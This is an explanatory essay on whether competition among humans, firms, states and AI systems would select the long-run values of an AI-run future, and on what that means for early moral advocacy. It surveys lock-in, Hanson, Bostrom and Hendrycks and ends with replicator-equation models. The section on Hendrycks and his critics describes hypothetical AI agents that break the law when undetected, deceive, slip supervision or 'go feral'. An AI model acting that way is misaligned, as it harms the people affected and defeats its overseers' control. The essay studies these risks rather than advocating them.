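# Whether competition would select the values of an AI-run future, and what that would mean for early moral advocacy

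## Three ways the values of an AI-run future could be settled

Philosophers, economists and AI researchers who think about the very long-term future disagree about how much today's moral beliefs will matter once AI does most of the world's work and makes many of its decisions. They disagree partly about what will happen to values, meaning the goals and moral commitments that guide powerful people, institutions and machines. A ruling group might use AI to fix its values permanently. Or values might keep changing, but along a course that depends heavily on what they were when the transition to AI began. In either case, a campaign that changes what people believe now could have effects for millions of years. A third possibility is that competition among many agents spreads whatever values help their holders survive and expand, regardless of what anyone advocated at the start.

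### Lock-in, from a frozen constitution to a head start

The idea that AI could settle values for good is usually called lock-in. *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It defines a feature of the future as locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. This uncertainty is measured by the forecast of an extremely well-informed observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations run their course. Before value lock-in, powerful actors might come to hold any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt one from outside it.

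Under this definition, the world can keep changing after lock-in. Human extinction counts as a lock-in event, and so would independent space expeditions scattering in different directions, if that made global coordination permanently impossible. The philosopher Toby Ord instead treats a feature as locked in when it is almost impossible to change, but this leaves unclear who has to find it impossible, especially in a society whose members were designed to dislike change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that their own definition does not distinguish a rash decision to entrench one person's current opinions from the settled view of a society that has reflected for a long time and remains open to argument. *What is lock-in?*, a survey of definitions on the forum LessWrong, reports a narrower definition that Riedel had proposed earlier, in which lock-in means that an AGI "singleton" (Nick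 Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the top) has values that never change.

Riedel's narrower version is close to hard freezing, a lock-in after which the values in force never change again. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how hard freezing might happen. In his example, one country, company or alliance dominates the world militarily after AGI and wants a particular constitution to hold forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It then gives that AGI the power to do so, perhaps by building every police and military robot to obey the constitution and refer unclear cases to the AGI. Copies of the AGI stored in many places protect against accidents. The enforcing systems could still drift as they learn, so the regime periodically reloads the original AGI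 to check them.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are confident that digital storage with error correction could preserve complex values almost indefinitely, and that a regime with uncontested dominance could fend off natural disasters and any rivals other than alien civilisations. They are less sure that anyone can align AI systems with the intended values and keep them aligned for that long. They argue mainly that such a regime is feasible, which leaves open whether anyone would build one.

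Under soft path dependence, values can still change, but where they end up depends heavily on where they started. MacAskill's example is whether the United States or China becomes the dominant world power after the creation of superintelligent AI that reliably serves its makers. He thinks the winner's identity would affect how good the far future is likely to be, even if that country's system of government changed beyond recognition over the following centuries. He also considers the possibility that the American founders have already had this kind of lasting influence. Their liberal values have survived for some 250 years in modified but recognisable form, and would last far longer if the United States reached superintelligence first and built AGI-enforced institutions on them.

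MacAskill points out that there is no sharp boundary between lock-in and predictable path dependence, because nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant". Lock-in, as Finnveden defines it, is roughly a large amount of predictable path dependence. MacAskill is responding to the objection that, extinction aside, the effects of present actions will "wash out" over long enough periods. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. That figure is his personal judgement rather than the output of a model.

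### What selection needs

Competitive selection is the process in which values spread or vanish according to how well their holders survive, grow and copy themselves. The logic comes from biology but does not depend on genes. Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three principles, and Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the idea. Individuals differ (variation), some kinds survive and reproduce at higher rates than others (unequal success), and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance). A population evolves while all three principles hold.

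Lewontin pointed out how little selection requires. Inheritance can be cultural, since there only needs to be a correlation between parent and offspring. Resources don't have to be scarce either, since two strains of bacteria with more than enough broth still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other.

He also reports test-tube experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues measured the process. In the presence of a chemical that interferes with copying, an ordinary strand of RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. At those rates, the ratio of mutant to ordinary RNA would grow about 40,000-fold in an hour if the ingredients lasted. Without the chemical, both forms doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage.

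So a trait's fitness depends on its environment, and a change in the environment can eliminate it. A value's fitness is how fast its holders, or the resources they control, multiply relative to others. Its fitness cost, *s*, is how much more slowly its holders grow each year than their rivals. If states that spend heavily on animal welfare grew by 2 per cent a year and otherwise similar states by 3 per cent, *s* would be 0.01.

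AI systems fit Lewontin's scheme easily. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) attributes the variation to the many developers building systems with different features and capabilities, and predicts that competition between them will determine which features become common. Inheritance is, if anything, stronger than in animals, because a developer can copy a trained system exactly and build its successor from the copy. Exact copying also makes hard freezing conceivable. Unequal success comes from customers, who keep using some systems and drop others, and from developers, who build on the systems that sold. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that when people select an AI for being more competitive, the result is easy to interpret as natural selection, even if they are in charge throughout as in deliberate breeding, because the competitive environment has supplied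 the criterion.

The parallel is rougher for firms and states. Firms differ in strategy and culture, and states in constitution and ideology. Both pass these on to later members through training, law and habit. Their success is also unequal: some firms profit while others go bankrupt, and some states gain more wealth, population and territory than others. A successful practice can also spread without any firm or state dying out. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance at Google DeepMind, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that pressure from a group with an advantage eventually forces the others to adopt its practice or lose their resources to it.

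The argument that competition would select values is weakest in assuming that values are inherited. Firms, cities and nations can last more or less indefinitely, as the economist Robin Hanson has observed, but their values often change greatly over time. Selection among firms has less effect when a firm will not much resemble its present self in thirty years.

Selection can also act at several levels at once, in different directions. In Lewontin's example, a mutant particle inside a mould's cells crowds out the normal kind, but cells with only mutants die, so both kinds persist. By analogy, a trait that helped an AI system spread within a company might ruin the company, or one that enriched a company might weaken the state where it operated.

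### Hanson's two routes to stable values

Hanson's remark about firms comes from *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias about MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Hanson agreed with most of the book but objected that MacAskill uses one term, value lock-in, for the end point of two very different processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and prevents any deviation. In the other, decentralised competition continues in a stable environment until the most "fit" values have become the most common, after which values change little.

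He doubts the takeover route. He argues that immortality guarantees neither victory nor constancy, since software is also immortal and still rots. He thinks a lasting takeover could happen only if a single AI improved itself so fast that it left everyone else behind, and he has long been sceptical of that.

The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one route may open the other. MacAskill wanted to keep a plurality of values from being outcompeted, and suggested measures such as international norms to stop any one country from becoming too populous. Hanson replied that any body strong enough to enforce such limits on competition could itself take over. He guesses that values would converge much faster under central regulation than under competition left alone. MacAskill recognized this tension and called it the lock-in paradox, the idea that people may need to lock in some institutions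 to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

MacAskill and Hanson also differ on the effect of competition between cultures, though the post does not dwell on this. In the passages Hanson quotes, MacAskill treats such competition as a reason why moral change is *contingent*, because a dominant culture entrenches itself and history could have produced a different one. Hanson treats it as a process that may lead to the same fit values from many starting points, which would reduce path dependence rather than add to it.

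### An unchosen future need not be a bad one

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi of the Centre for the Governance of AI calls the outcome of unchecked competition an evolutionary future, defined as one in which competition pushes the world "in a direction that almost no one would have chosen". Assadi's main historical example is farming, which spread because farmers could feed more people on the same land and so tended to win fights with foragers, though most people would probably have rejected it if they had been asked.

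He counts a compromise that leaves every party partly dissatisfied as a chosen future, provided it lies within the range the dominant actors would have bargained over. Markets and elections do not make a future evolutionary in his sense if somebody set them up for a purpose. An evolutionary future must also depart from what the dominant actors would have chosen in a large and persistent way.

Assadi says the term is "not defined in normative terms", so an evolutionary future might be a good one. He notes that the present world, largely a product of evolutionary processes, contains many good things. The bad case is called value erosion, Dafoe's term for the loss of much of the future's value through competitive pressure. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, worried that competition could in the long run multiply "forms of life (countries, companies, autonomous AIs)" that lock in bad values.

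Dafoe (2022) described the mechanism in a handbook chapter, generalising the worry that AI developers in a race will skimp on safety. Whenever something of value trades off against performance in a high-stakes contest, the contest pushes people to give it up. He suggests that privacy and relative equality may be present-day examples. Whether an evolutionary future would amount to value erosion therefore depends on how closely the traits that competition favours match what is good, and Assadi thinks it would be strange to assume a perfect match without further argument.

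Assadi also describes how the routes could combine. Competition may change what actors want, perhaps because digital minds that can be copied and modified evolve to suit their jobs. If someone later ends competition and fixes the future's course, their choice will reflect preferences that competition has already changed.

### Early moral advocacy and the inference against it

Early moral advocacy means efforts, before or during the transition to advanced AI, to spread particular moral values. Much of it aims to widen the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests a person or society counts. Advocates might want that circle to include farmed animals, wild animals, or any digital minds that turn out to have interests. The case for doing this early relies on lock-in. In a line that Hanson quotes, MacAskill urged "as much moral progress as possible before any point of lock-in". His later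 essay gives a concrete reason to act early. Once people can design their successors, whether AI systems or children, they may build in the moral norms that prevail at the time, and moral change would no longer come from one generation replacing another. If those norms ignored animals, later generations could go on ignoring them.

The case for early advocacy is strongest under hard freezing, because whatever the regime's founders believe about animals or digital minds goes into the constitution and stays there. But it also holds under soft path dependence, where a society that starts with a wider moral circle is more likely to end with one, even if much else changes along the way. An advocate can therefore be quite unsure how firmly AI will entrench values and still think the work worthwhile.

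Competition threatens the case for early moral advocacy in a different way. Suppose many agents compete for a very long time, some values make their holders grow faster than others, and no world government, strong coordination or advantage for defenders protects the less competitive. The values whose holders grow fastest would eventually become the most common whatever the starting proportions, so doubling the number of people with a wide moral circle at the outset would not change the result. If competition selects values in this way, advocacy now would change almost nothing in the far future, however firmly values would otherwise have been locked in. This leaves aside any good that advocacy does in the meantime.

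On this view, there may be no lock-in event to prepare for. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a possible future in which intelligent life spreads through the stars under Darwinian pressure and quickly evolves towards maximal reproductive fitness. They class this with the views on which the future is basically determined today. An observer who had watched millions of civilisations all arrive at the same values would have known from the start which values the next one would reach.

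## The argument that competition selects values for fitness

The argument behind that forecast applies Lewontin's principles to values. It has four premises:

1. Many agents (people, firms, states or AI systems) hold different values and are free to act on them.
2. Each agent passes its values on fairly faithfully to copies, successors or heirs.
3. Some values carry a fitness cost, because their holders spend resources on something other than growth.
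4. Nobody stops the competition, and it lasts long enough for small differences in growth to compound.

If all four hold, the values that reduce fitness least end up with nearly all the resources, however rare they were at the start. Hanson (2003) gave a very short version of this argument on a mailing list, in reply to Robert Bradbury, who had proposed that advanced life naturally comes to want invisibility and loses interest in spreading. Hanson answered that Bradbury was projecting his own desires. Without unified control of the universe, he wrote, nobody can take over evolution for long, so "the only natural preferences are those that result in the 'most' progeny".

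Most writers add that people today have reason to fear the values that would win. The case against early moral advocacy doesn't depend on this claim, because advocacy fails if the values it promotes disappear, even if tolerable ones replace them.

### Bostrom's case against trusting evolution

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) argues against what he calls the Panglossian view that evolution's past record gives good grounds for expecting it to keep moving in desirable directions. Evolution has led from simple replicators to conscious minds, and technology has since lengthened lives and spread knowledge. Bostrom replies that much of this may have been luck, and that people would see a record of success either way. If life had died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it arose, anyone able to think about the question would still live on one of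 the remaining planets, after a long run of good luck. Even if the rise of intelligence was close to inevitable, the trend could still reverse.

Bostrom gives two scenarios in which it turns, both involving uploads, which are software emulations of scanned human brains. In "The Mindless Outsourcers", uploads start paying for mental work that they used to do themselves. One hires an arithmetic module to do its accounts, then a language module, then an executive module to run its life. Modules built to a common standard work together better, so they earn more. Uploads that insist on doing their own thinking are like people who grow their own vegetables, and more efficient rivals outcompete them. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society that contains nobody whose welfare matters. Bostrom worries that none of these machines would be conscious. He does not mind that machines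 have replaced biological humans, since he thinks a mind on silicon can matter as much as one made of neurons.

In the "All-Work-And-No-Fun" scenario, the workers stay conscious, but the fittest way of life is "non-stop high-intensity drudgery". People enjoy humour, love, games and art because a taste for them helped their ancestors. Bostrom sees no reason to be confident that this taste will keep helping.

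Bostrom doubts that play and art would survive as advertisements of fitness. A peacock's tail shows that the bird is fit enough to carry it, and a poem or a party may show something similar about a person. But much display in nature serves sexual selection, and uploads would not reproduce sexually. Auditors might also inspect a mind directly, much as lenders already trust bank statements over expensive watches. And some displays are pure waste, like the Kwakiutl potlatch ceremonies in which rival chiefs destroyed great quantities of wealth.

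Bostrom distinguishes two ways in which "eudaemonic" agents, his name for those that keep consciousness and hobbyist interests, could lose. They might run out of resources and die out, or they might keep their numbers while their share of the population and its wealth shrinks towards nothing. A reply to Hanson on Econlib (2009) uses the same distinction, arguing that less fertile families become a small fraction of the population but their numbers need not fall as long as they replace themselves. The second outcome may comfort someone who mainly wants good lives to continue. Bostrom calls even this a disaster, because the fitness-maximisers would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported far more of what he values.

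Selection for fitness would be hard to prevent by stopping new variants from arising. Error-correcting codes could make copying almost perfect, but learning, new abilities and new combinations of modules would still produce unexpected changes, and a society that banned all of these would stagnate. Besides, some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure if that helped them multiply. Bostrom therefore turns to changing which traits are fit, for instance by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds of the kind he wants to keep.

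Bostrom argues that a free market would not preserve eudaemonic agents unaided. Powerful fitness-maximisers might rob them or buy favourable laws, and would reach unclaimed space sooner. The eudaemonic agents' own values might also drift. Millions of people might want such agents to exist far in the future, but each would leave others to pay for them. A single country could impose a tax to support them, but it would then grow more slowly than its rivals, and selection would resume between countries. Rulers who foresaw this might abandon the policy before any rival overtook them. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because it would have no outside competitors to overtake it if it put something ahead of growth.

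Bostrom's singleton could be a world government, a stable alliance, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code so widely shared that it enforces itself. He warns that creating one might raise the risk of a permanent, global tyranny. He says there is no strong reason for or against treating his dystopias as the default. The argument depends most on its premise about what reduces fitness, and Bostrom shows only that consciousness and leisure might reduce it.

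### Why present wealth might not last

The last two centuries seem to be evidence against this argument. Living standards have risen, and most people in rich countries spend freely on things that do nothing for survival. Bostrom replies that humans are in an evolutionary disequilibrium. Their desires evolved in a different world and no longer maximise their number of offspring. If they did, many more men would want to donate to sperm banks. Human biology also slows population growth, since a couple can have about one child a year and each child takes some fifteen years to mature. An upload could make an adult copy of itself almost at once. The population might then double in days, while resources would grow only polynomially, even with expansion into space at the speed of light.

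The mechanism is named after Thomas Malthus, who argued that higher wages would lead workers to raise more surviving children until wages fell again. An example shows how it could return after a long absence. A country has 1 million people, who each need one unit of income to survive. Its total income is 20 times what they all need, is shared equally, and grows by 1 per cent a year. Families that exactly replace themselves make up 990,000 of the people, and the other 10,000 belong to a group that grows by 3 per cent a year.

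| Year | Total income (millions of units) | Population (millions) | Income per head | Share of the fast-growing group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1.0 | 20 | 1% |
| 100 | 54 | 1.2 | 46 | 16% |
| 200 | 146 | 4.7 | 31 | 79% |
| 300 | 396 | 72 | 5.5 | 99% |
| 388 | 950 | 958 | 1.0 | 99.9% |

For about 130 years everyone gets richer, and an observer in year 100 could reasonably think Malthus was wrong. Then the small group becomes large enough to pull down income per head, which is back at subsistence by year 388. From then on, the population can grow no faster than the economy. The original majority now makes up about one person in a thousand. Its members could have stayed rich if they had kept secure title to their wealth, an outcome Bostrom treats as a milder kind of losing.

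Hanson made the same point about the present in *This is the Dream Time* (2009). If income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000 in a million years, but by his estimate the galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms, so growth must slow. Fertility has fallen in rich countries, but some subgroups still have large families. He mentions the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect whose women have nine children on average, by Bostrom's figures. Hanson expects that, unless strong central controls prevent it, such groups will outgrow the economy until most people live near subsistence.

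Subsistence matters to the argument about values because a surplus lets people act in ways that reduce their fitness. A rich family can give a tenth of its income to animal shelters and still raise as many children as it wants, which a family with barely enough to live on can't do. Hanson calls the present a "dreamtime" because its wealth protects people who act on false beliefs or on values that do not help them multiply. Assadi adds that technology now changes so fast that no set of institutions has time to displace the rest before conditions change again. If technical progress eventually slowed, selection could catch up.

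Hanson has since applied this reasoning to the moral circle. In *We Moderns Are Status-Drunk* (2021), he guesses that humans evolved to judge their rank by their absolute wealth, which worked until whole societies became rich. High-ranking members of a group tend to make peace and look after more of its members, so industrial wealth would have widened moral circles by making nearly everyone feel high-ranking. If he is right, the concern that advocates hope to extend to animals or digital minds depends partly on a mistaken sense of high rank, which he expects evolution to correct slowly. The theory fits many known trends, from longer lives to smaller families, but Hanson chose it to fit them and reports no independent test.

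Others dispute the forecast of subsistence. *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a reply to Hanson's posts, gives an initial list of six ways to avoid it and warns against treating any far-future outcome as inevitable just because we can't think of more exceptions. Hanson leaves some room for choice. He wrote in 2009 that history may now depend on a few crucial coordination decisions, and that people's delusions could lead them to do something wonderful or horrible that permanently changes their descendants' options.

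### What selection would make colonists want

Hanson (1998) had already analyzed selection formally in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, which asked how colonists would behave if they spread from star to star for a very long time. He assumed that their values vary or can change, that colonies make their own decisions, and that nobody can enforce ownership of an unsettled system, so it goes to whoever arrives first.

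A colony lands, gathers resources for a while, and spends them on launching "seeds" towards other stars. Let *R* be the resources it gathers (after fixed costs), *C* the cost of one seed, and *A* the number of seeds it must launch to expect one to survive the flight. Each frontier colony then expects to found this many new colonies:

*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*)

If a generation covers a distance *x* and takes a time *T* from one landing to the next, the frontier moves at speed *x*/*T*. Selection favours the strategy that maximises this speed while keeping *G* at least 1. If *G* were 2, some colonists could launch earlier or fly farther and still grow in number, so they would pull ahead and become the new frontier. The frontier stops speeding up only when colonists have turned all their spare growth into speed and *G* equals 1. At that point, on average only one of the seeds that a frontier colony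 launches founds another colony.

The waste could be enormous. If seeds face a constant risk of destruction per unit of distance, making them twice as tough reduces the number needed to its square root. A colony that would need a trillion plain seeds would need only a million tougher ones, so it would be willing to spend up to a million times as many resources on each.

Selection also affects colonists who fall behind the frontier. If they keep their ancestors' preferences, they hurry to catch up and have little interest in building a lasting civilisation where they are. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and mostly spares the slow-burning trunks. Like the trunks, resources that cannot support rapid growth stay unused, and Hanson admits that slower waves of colonists with quite different preferences might follow to use them. The model's predictions are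 therefore firmer about which values lead the expansion than about which values eventually fill the space behind it.

His argument depends mostly on the assumptions that nobody owns unsettled systems and that selection has many generations to act. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson wrote that whether colonists strip their surroundings or disturb them as little as possible depends on how strongly people coordinate during a crucial era. In *Space races*, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute questioned the second assumption. They argued that Hanson's colonists make short hops, whereas ships that cross very long distances in one flight would need few generations, so competition might produce different strategies. Carl Shulman raised a separate doubt on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), that patient colonists with good values could expand just as fast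 and enjoy the proceeds later.

In *On Evolved Values*, a 2021 post on his blog, Hanson considers what selected agents would want. Evolution gave humans a jumble of desires that led them to have descendants in past environments. A creature that reasons abstractly and faces many new environments would do better with one simple aim. Hanson therefore expects later generations, biological or artificial, to directly value having more descendants and to know that they do. Social rules would redirect this selection without ending it. For example, if a democratic world government rationed reproduction, selection would favor those best at influencing that government.

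Hanson imagines someone whose actions are spreading the colour purple. The spread of purple does not show that this person is winning the evolutionary contest, because purple will eventually decline if the other habits and traits that led them to promote it are dying out. By the same logic, a moral view could win converts for a century and still disappear if its holders kept growing more slowly than everyone else. This argument also relies on successors keeping their predecessors' values.

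### Competition that nobody wants

Competition can prevent people from acting on values they still hold. The best-known popular version of this idea is Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). In one of his examples, rats on an island have food to spare and spend their leisure making art. When the island fills up, a sect that gives up art has more time to gather food and raise young, and the other rats must copy it or dwindle. Alexander collects similar cases from arms races, business and politics. They follow the pattern Dafoe described, in which rivals match each sacrifice until everyone is worse off and in much the same relative position as before.

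Alexander thinks spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers or voters, and coordination have so far kept such traps from taking full effect, and that technology may weaken these protections. His argument depends most on the fourth premise, that no one can stop the race. It depends much less on inheritance than Hanson's does, since all the rats in his example could go on loving art while none of them made any. Like Bostrom, he sees a way out in a single power above the competition, in his case a superintelligence with human values.

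In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues argue that people could lose influence over their own institutions without any AI seizing power. Economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over those roles, competition favours the organisations that rely on people least, and institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. These effects reinforce each other. For example, a government that draws its revenue from AI companies may write laws to suit them. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become irreversible. Their case depends above all on the claim that institutions have served people because they needed them. If laws and shared moral commitments have mattered more than economic dependence, people could lose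 their jobs and keep much of their power.

### Hendrycks and his critics

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in 2019 that AI systems will lack the human drive for dominance because natural selection did not make them. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, disputes that premise in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, arguing that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour.

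In Hendrycks's account, ordinary business decisions drive the selection. Companies give AI agents goals along with constraints such as "don't break the law". A less scrupulous company changes this to "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agent has more options, so it does slightly better whenever an undetected offence would be profitable. Supervisors check the agents carefully at first, then stop after months without an error. Successful agents spread as rivals copy them, and a generation may take minutes, compared with decades for humans. He stresses that even if some developers build altruistic systems, less altruistic ones could displace them, but he accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent this.

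Hendrycks uses "selfish" for behaviour that increases an agent's own propagation, often at others' expense, whatever the agent intends. By this definition, he says, an AI that takes over a person's job is often selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* extends the term to AI that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors, because this reduces human control. Such a broad definition makes it easy to show that selection favours selfishness, but it also weakens the conclusions that can be drawn from this, since Hendrycks lists real usefulness to the user among the traits that could help an AI spread. His gloomier conclusion requires harmful traits, such as deception or a willingness to break the law, to beat harmless usefulness often enough to become dominant.

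The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), complained that Hendrycks had a string of verbal arguments and no model, although he could have adapted one of the many models in evolutionary biology and economics. The criticism is fair, because without a model nobody can tell whether a small advantage for law-breaking agents would let them take over in a decade or would be cancelled out by occasional fines.

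The fullest reply is *The Selfish Machine*, by Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, published in *Philosophical Studies*. Boudry says he set out to disprove Hendrycks's prediction, while Friederich was much more worried about AI risk. The paper compares AI development to domestication. People bred dogs and cattle for docility, and developers with foresight can choose obedient, unaggressive systems in the same way. The paper argues that with such planning, even a fiercely competitive market need not favour selfish traits. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems could put human societies in grave danger if they "go feral", reproducing on their own without human supervision.

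Domestication protects the owner better than it protects anyone else. A company might want an AI that obeys it perfectly and cheats its customers, and by the breeder's standard that AI is tame. Obedient machines also do nothing to preserve their owners' generosity, so competition between owners could still erode concern for animals or future people. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (May 2026) reported that the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry and two co-authors had since taken up the argument in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

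### Humans, human labour and good values

These writers predict different losses. Hendrycks mainly fears that humans will lose out to AI systems. *Gradual Disempowerment* traces the loss of human influence to the loss of demand for human labour. Bostrom and Hanson ask which values survive, and their argument depends little on whether humans hold them.

Any of these losses could happen without the others. Human labour could become worthless while people who own shares in AI companies live well and spend their income on whatever they value. Humans could lose control to machines that care about all sentient beings more consistently than people did. Good values could disappear in a world that humans still run, if the most ruthless human-led firms and states kept outgrowing the rest.

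Each case poses a different problem for early moral advocacy. If AI outcompetes only human labour, advocates may keep their influence by persuading the owners of capital. If humans lose control to AI, campaigns aimed at voters and consumers matter less, and the values that developers build into the systems matter more. Persuading people and shaping AI systems' values would both become nearly pointless in the long run only if good values lost out to fitter ones, whoever held them. Even strong evidence that AI will outperform people at most jobs does not by itself show that competition would select values.

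### How bad a selected future would be

Bostrom thinks evolution could end in a world with nobody in it to benefit, and Hendrycks expects it to harm people more than it helps them. Hanson accepts much of their reasoning but is far calmer about the result. In 2009 he wrote that descendants living near subsistence would be "basically happy". In *On Evolved Values* he called the prospect of descendants who simply want descendants one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knew, but added that he had long been used to the idea. In *Earth: A Status Report* (2023) he accepted that evolution would keep changing his descendants, "including as needed their values".

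He sees only one way to escape this, which is for a strong government over the whole of civilisation to stop evolution or slow it greatly. He thinks this would not be worth doing, because a civilisation that kept its inherited values in a changing universe might slowly decay, and the policy would work only until the civilisation met aliens who had continued to evolve.

Elsewhere on Overcoming Bias, Hanson questions whether today's values deserve such protection. He argues that the strongest selection has usually come from activities that people call evil, such as war in the farming era and capitalism in the industrial one. He thinks the shared values of rich societies have been drifting quickly into forms that do not help those societies survive. To preserve something unusual, such as open inquiry, he would build it into a package of practices that competes well, and he thinks capitalism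 would have to run most things in it. He hopes that with luck some of what people now prize would survive. But in *Dreamtime Drift*, written fifteen years after his original essay, he conceded that he had not thought enough about how hard and painful a return to stronger selection might be.

This dispute is partly about whose standards to use. Hanson gives little weight to the preferences of one unusually rich period. But someone might think that concern for animals is a moral discovery, and that people could be right about it even if it spread by accident. That person has no reason to accept its loss just because later generations won't miss it.

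Nobody has settled the factual question of whether minds selected by competition would be happy. Hanson says the poor descendants he describes will be, but his 2009 essay gives no argument for this. Bostrom imagines drudgery, but a worker who enjoys a task might do it better than one who hates it. Assadi observes that digital minds competing for work might evolve more joy in their jobs or more fear of underperforming. Either could make a mind work harder, and which one motivates better at lower cost may largely determine how good such a future would be for those who live in it.

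## Formal models of how long an early advantage lasts

Cowen complained that Hendrycks had no model, and the same is true of most writing on competition and values. The four premises therefore leave open how quickly fitter values would crowd out the rest. Anyone who hopes that moral advocacy now will matter in the far future needs to know that speed. Simple equations from population genetics and evolutionary game theory can be used to calculate it once someone chooses a few rates. The only available guide to those rates is the speed of past cultural selection, so the worked figures here illustrate how the equations behave and are not forecasts.

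### Two values that grow at different rates

Suppose that people or AI systems with a wide moral circle control a share *x* of the world's resources, and rivals without one control the rest. The advocated value has a fitness cost *s*, so its holders grow at a rate *f* each year while the rivals grow at *f* + *s*. The replicator equation, the standard tool of evolutionary game theory, relates the change in a group's share to the gap between its fitness and the average:

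d*x*/d*t* = *x* × (own fitness − average fitness)

The average fitness is *f* + *s*(1 − *x*), because a fraction 1 − *x* of all resources grows faster by *s*. Subtracting this from *f* leaves:

d*x*/d*t* = −*s* *x* (1 − *x*)

The result is easier to see in odds, meaning the advocated value's share divided by everyone else's. A share of 10 per cent is odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.11. Under this equation the odds shrink by the same proportion every year, whatever the share happens to be:

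odds after *t* years = starting odds × exp(−*st*)

Doubling the starting odds, which would raise a 10 per cent share to about 18 per cent, delays the decline by ln 2 / *s* years but does not change its rate. The delay is the time the odds take to fall to where they would otherwise have started.

| Fitness cost *s*, per year | Years for a 10% share to fall to odds of one in a million | Delay gained by doubling the starting odds |
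|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11,600 | 693 years |
| 1% | 1,160 | 69 years |
| 10% | 116 | 7 years |

The delay depends on the logarithm of the starting odds, so even very large successes add little time. If advocates raised their share from 10 per cent to 99 per cent, their odds would rise 891-fold, but they would gain only about 680 years at a fitness disadvantage of *s* = 1 per cent per year. Doubling the odds would add a million years only if *s* were below about 0.7 parts per million per year.

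Added up over the whole future, a 10 per cent starting share at *s* = 1 per cent gives the advocated value the equivalent of about 10.5 years of control over all the world's resources. Doubling the odds raises this to about 20 years. That might do a great deal of good by ordinary standards, but it is far less than the millions of years of influence that make lock-in seem so important.

The decline can also be hard to see while it is happening. In lecture notes on population genetics, Barton (2016) plots the odds of a gene variant on a logarithmic scale and gets a straight line with slope *s*. In his example, a variant with a 1 per cent advantage that starts at one copy in 100,000 takes over a thousand generations to become common, but spends only a small part of that time at intermediate frequencies. Similarly, if a rival value has an advantage *s* of 1 per cent a year and the advocated value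 starts with all but a 100,000th of the world's resources, the advocated value keeps more than 90 per cent for about 930 years, then falls to 10 per cent in the next 440. Several centuries of moral consensus would therefore be weak evidence that nothing was displacing the advocated value.

The same equation can describe people copying one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) derives it by assuming that people switch away from a strategy at a rate that depends on how much worse than average it does, and notes that at this level of abstraction it makes little difference whether the evolution is biological or cultural. The difference matters a good deal for AI, because a value can spread through the growth of successful agents without anyone changing their mind, but imitation cannot spread it to an agent that is unable to change its values.

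### When holders change their minds

The equation so far assumes that everyone keeps their values for good and passes them on perfectly. Let a fraction *v* of the value's holders abandon it each year, and a fraction *u* of everyone else adopt it:

d*x*/d*t* = −*s* *x* (1 − *x*) − *v* *x* + *u* (1 − *x*)

Geneticists use nearly the same equation to explain why harmful gene variants persist. Selection removes them while mutation creates new ones, and their frequency settles where the two rates match. For an organism with one copy of each gene, lecture notes from the University of Washington give this equilibrium frequency as µ/*s*, the mutation rate divided by the reduction in fitness the variant causes. In the model of values, the adoption rate *u* corresponds to the mutation rate.

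If the growth difference *s* is 1 per cent a year, the abandonment rate *v* is 0.1 per cent and the conversion rate *u* is 0.01 per cent, a rare advocated value loses about 1.1 per cent of its share each year and gains 0.01 percentage points from new converts. Its share therefore settles at about 0.9 per cent. A small lead above that level decays with a time constant of about 90 years, so roughly 37 per cent remains after 90 years and 14 per cent after 180. If the value's holders start with 90 per cent of the world's resources, they have about 2.9 per cent after 500 years and 0.9 per cent after 1,000. If they start with 10 per cent, their share also falls to 0.9 per cent within 1,000 years.

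Adoption keeps the value from disappearing. Without abandonment or adoption, the 10 per cent share would have fallen to about 0.0005 per cent after 1,000 years. If something permanently doubled the rate of adoption, the long-run share would rise to about 1.8 per cent. In this model, an advocate who founds an institution that keeps winning converts therefore raises the share for as long as the institution works, while winning converts only once has no lasting effect.

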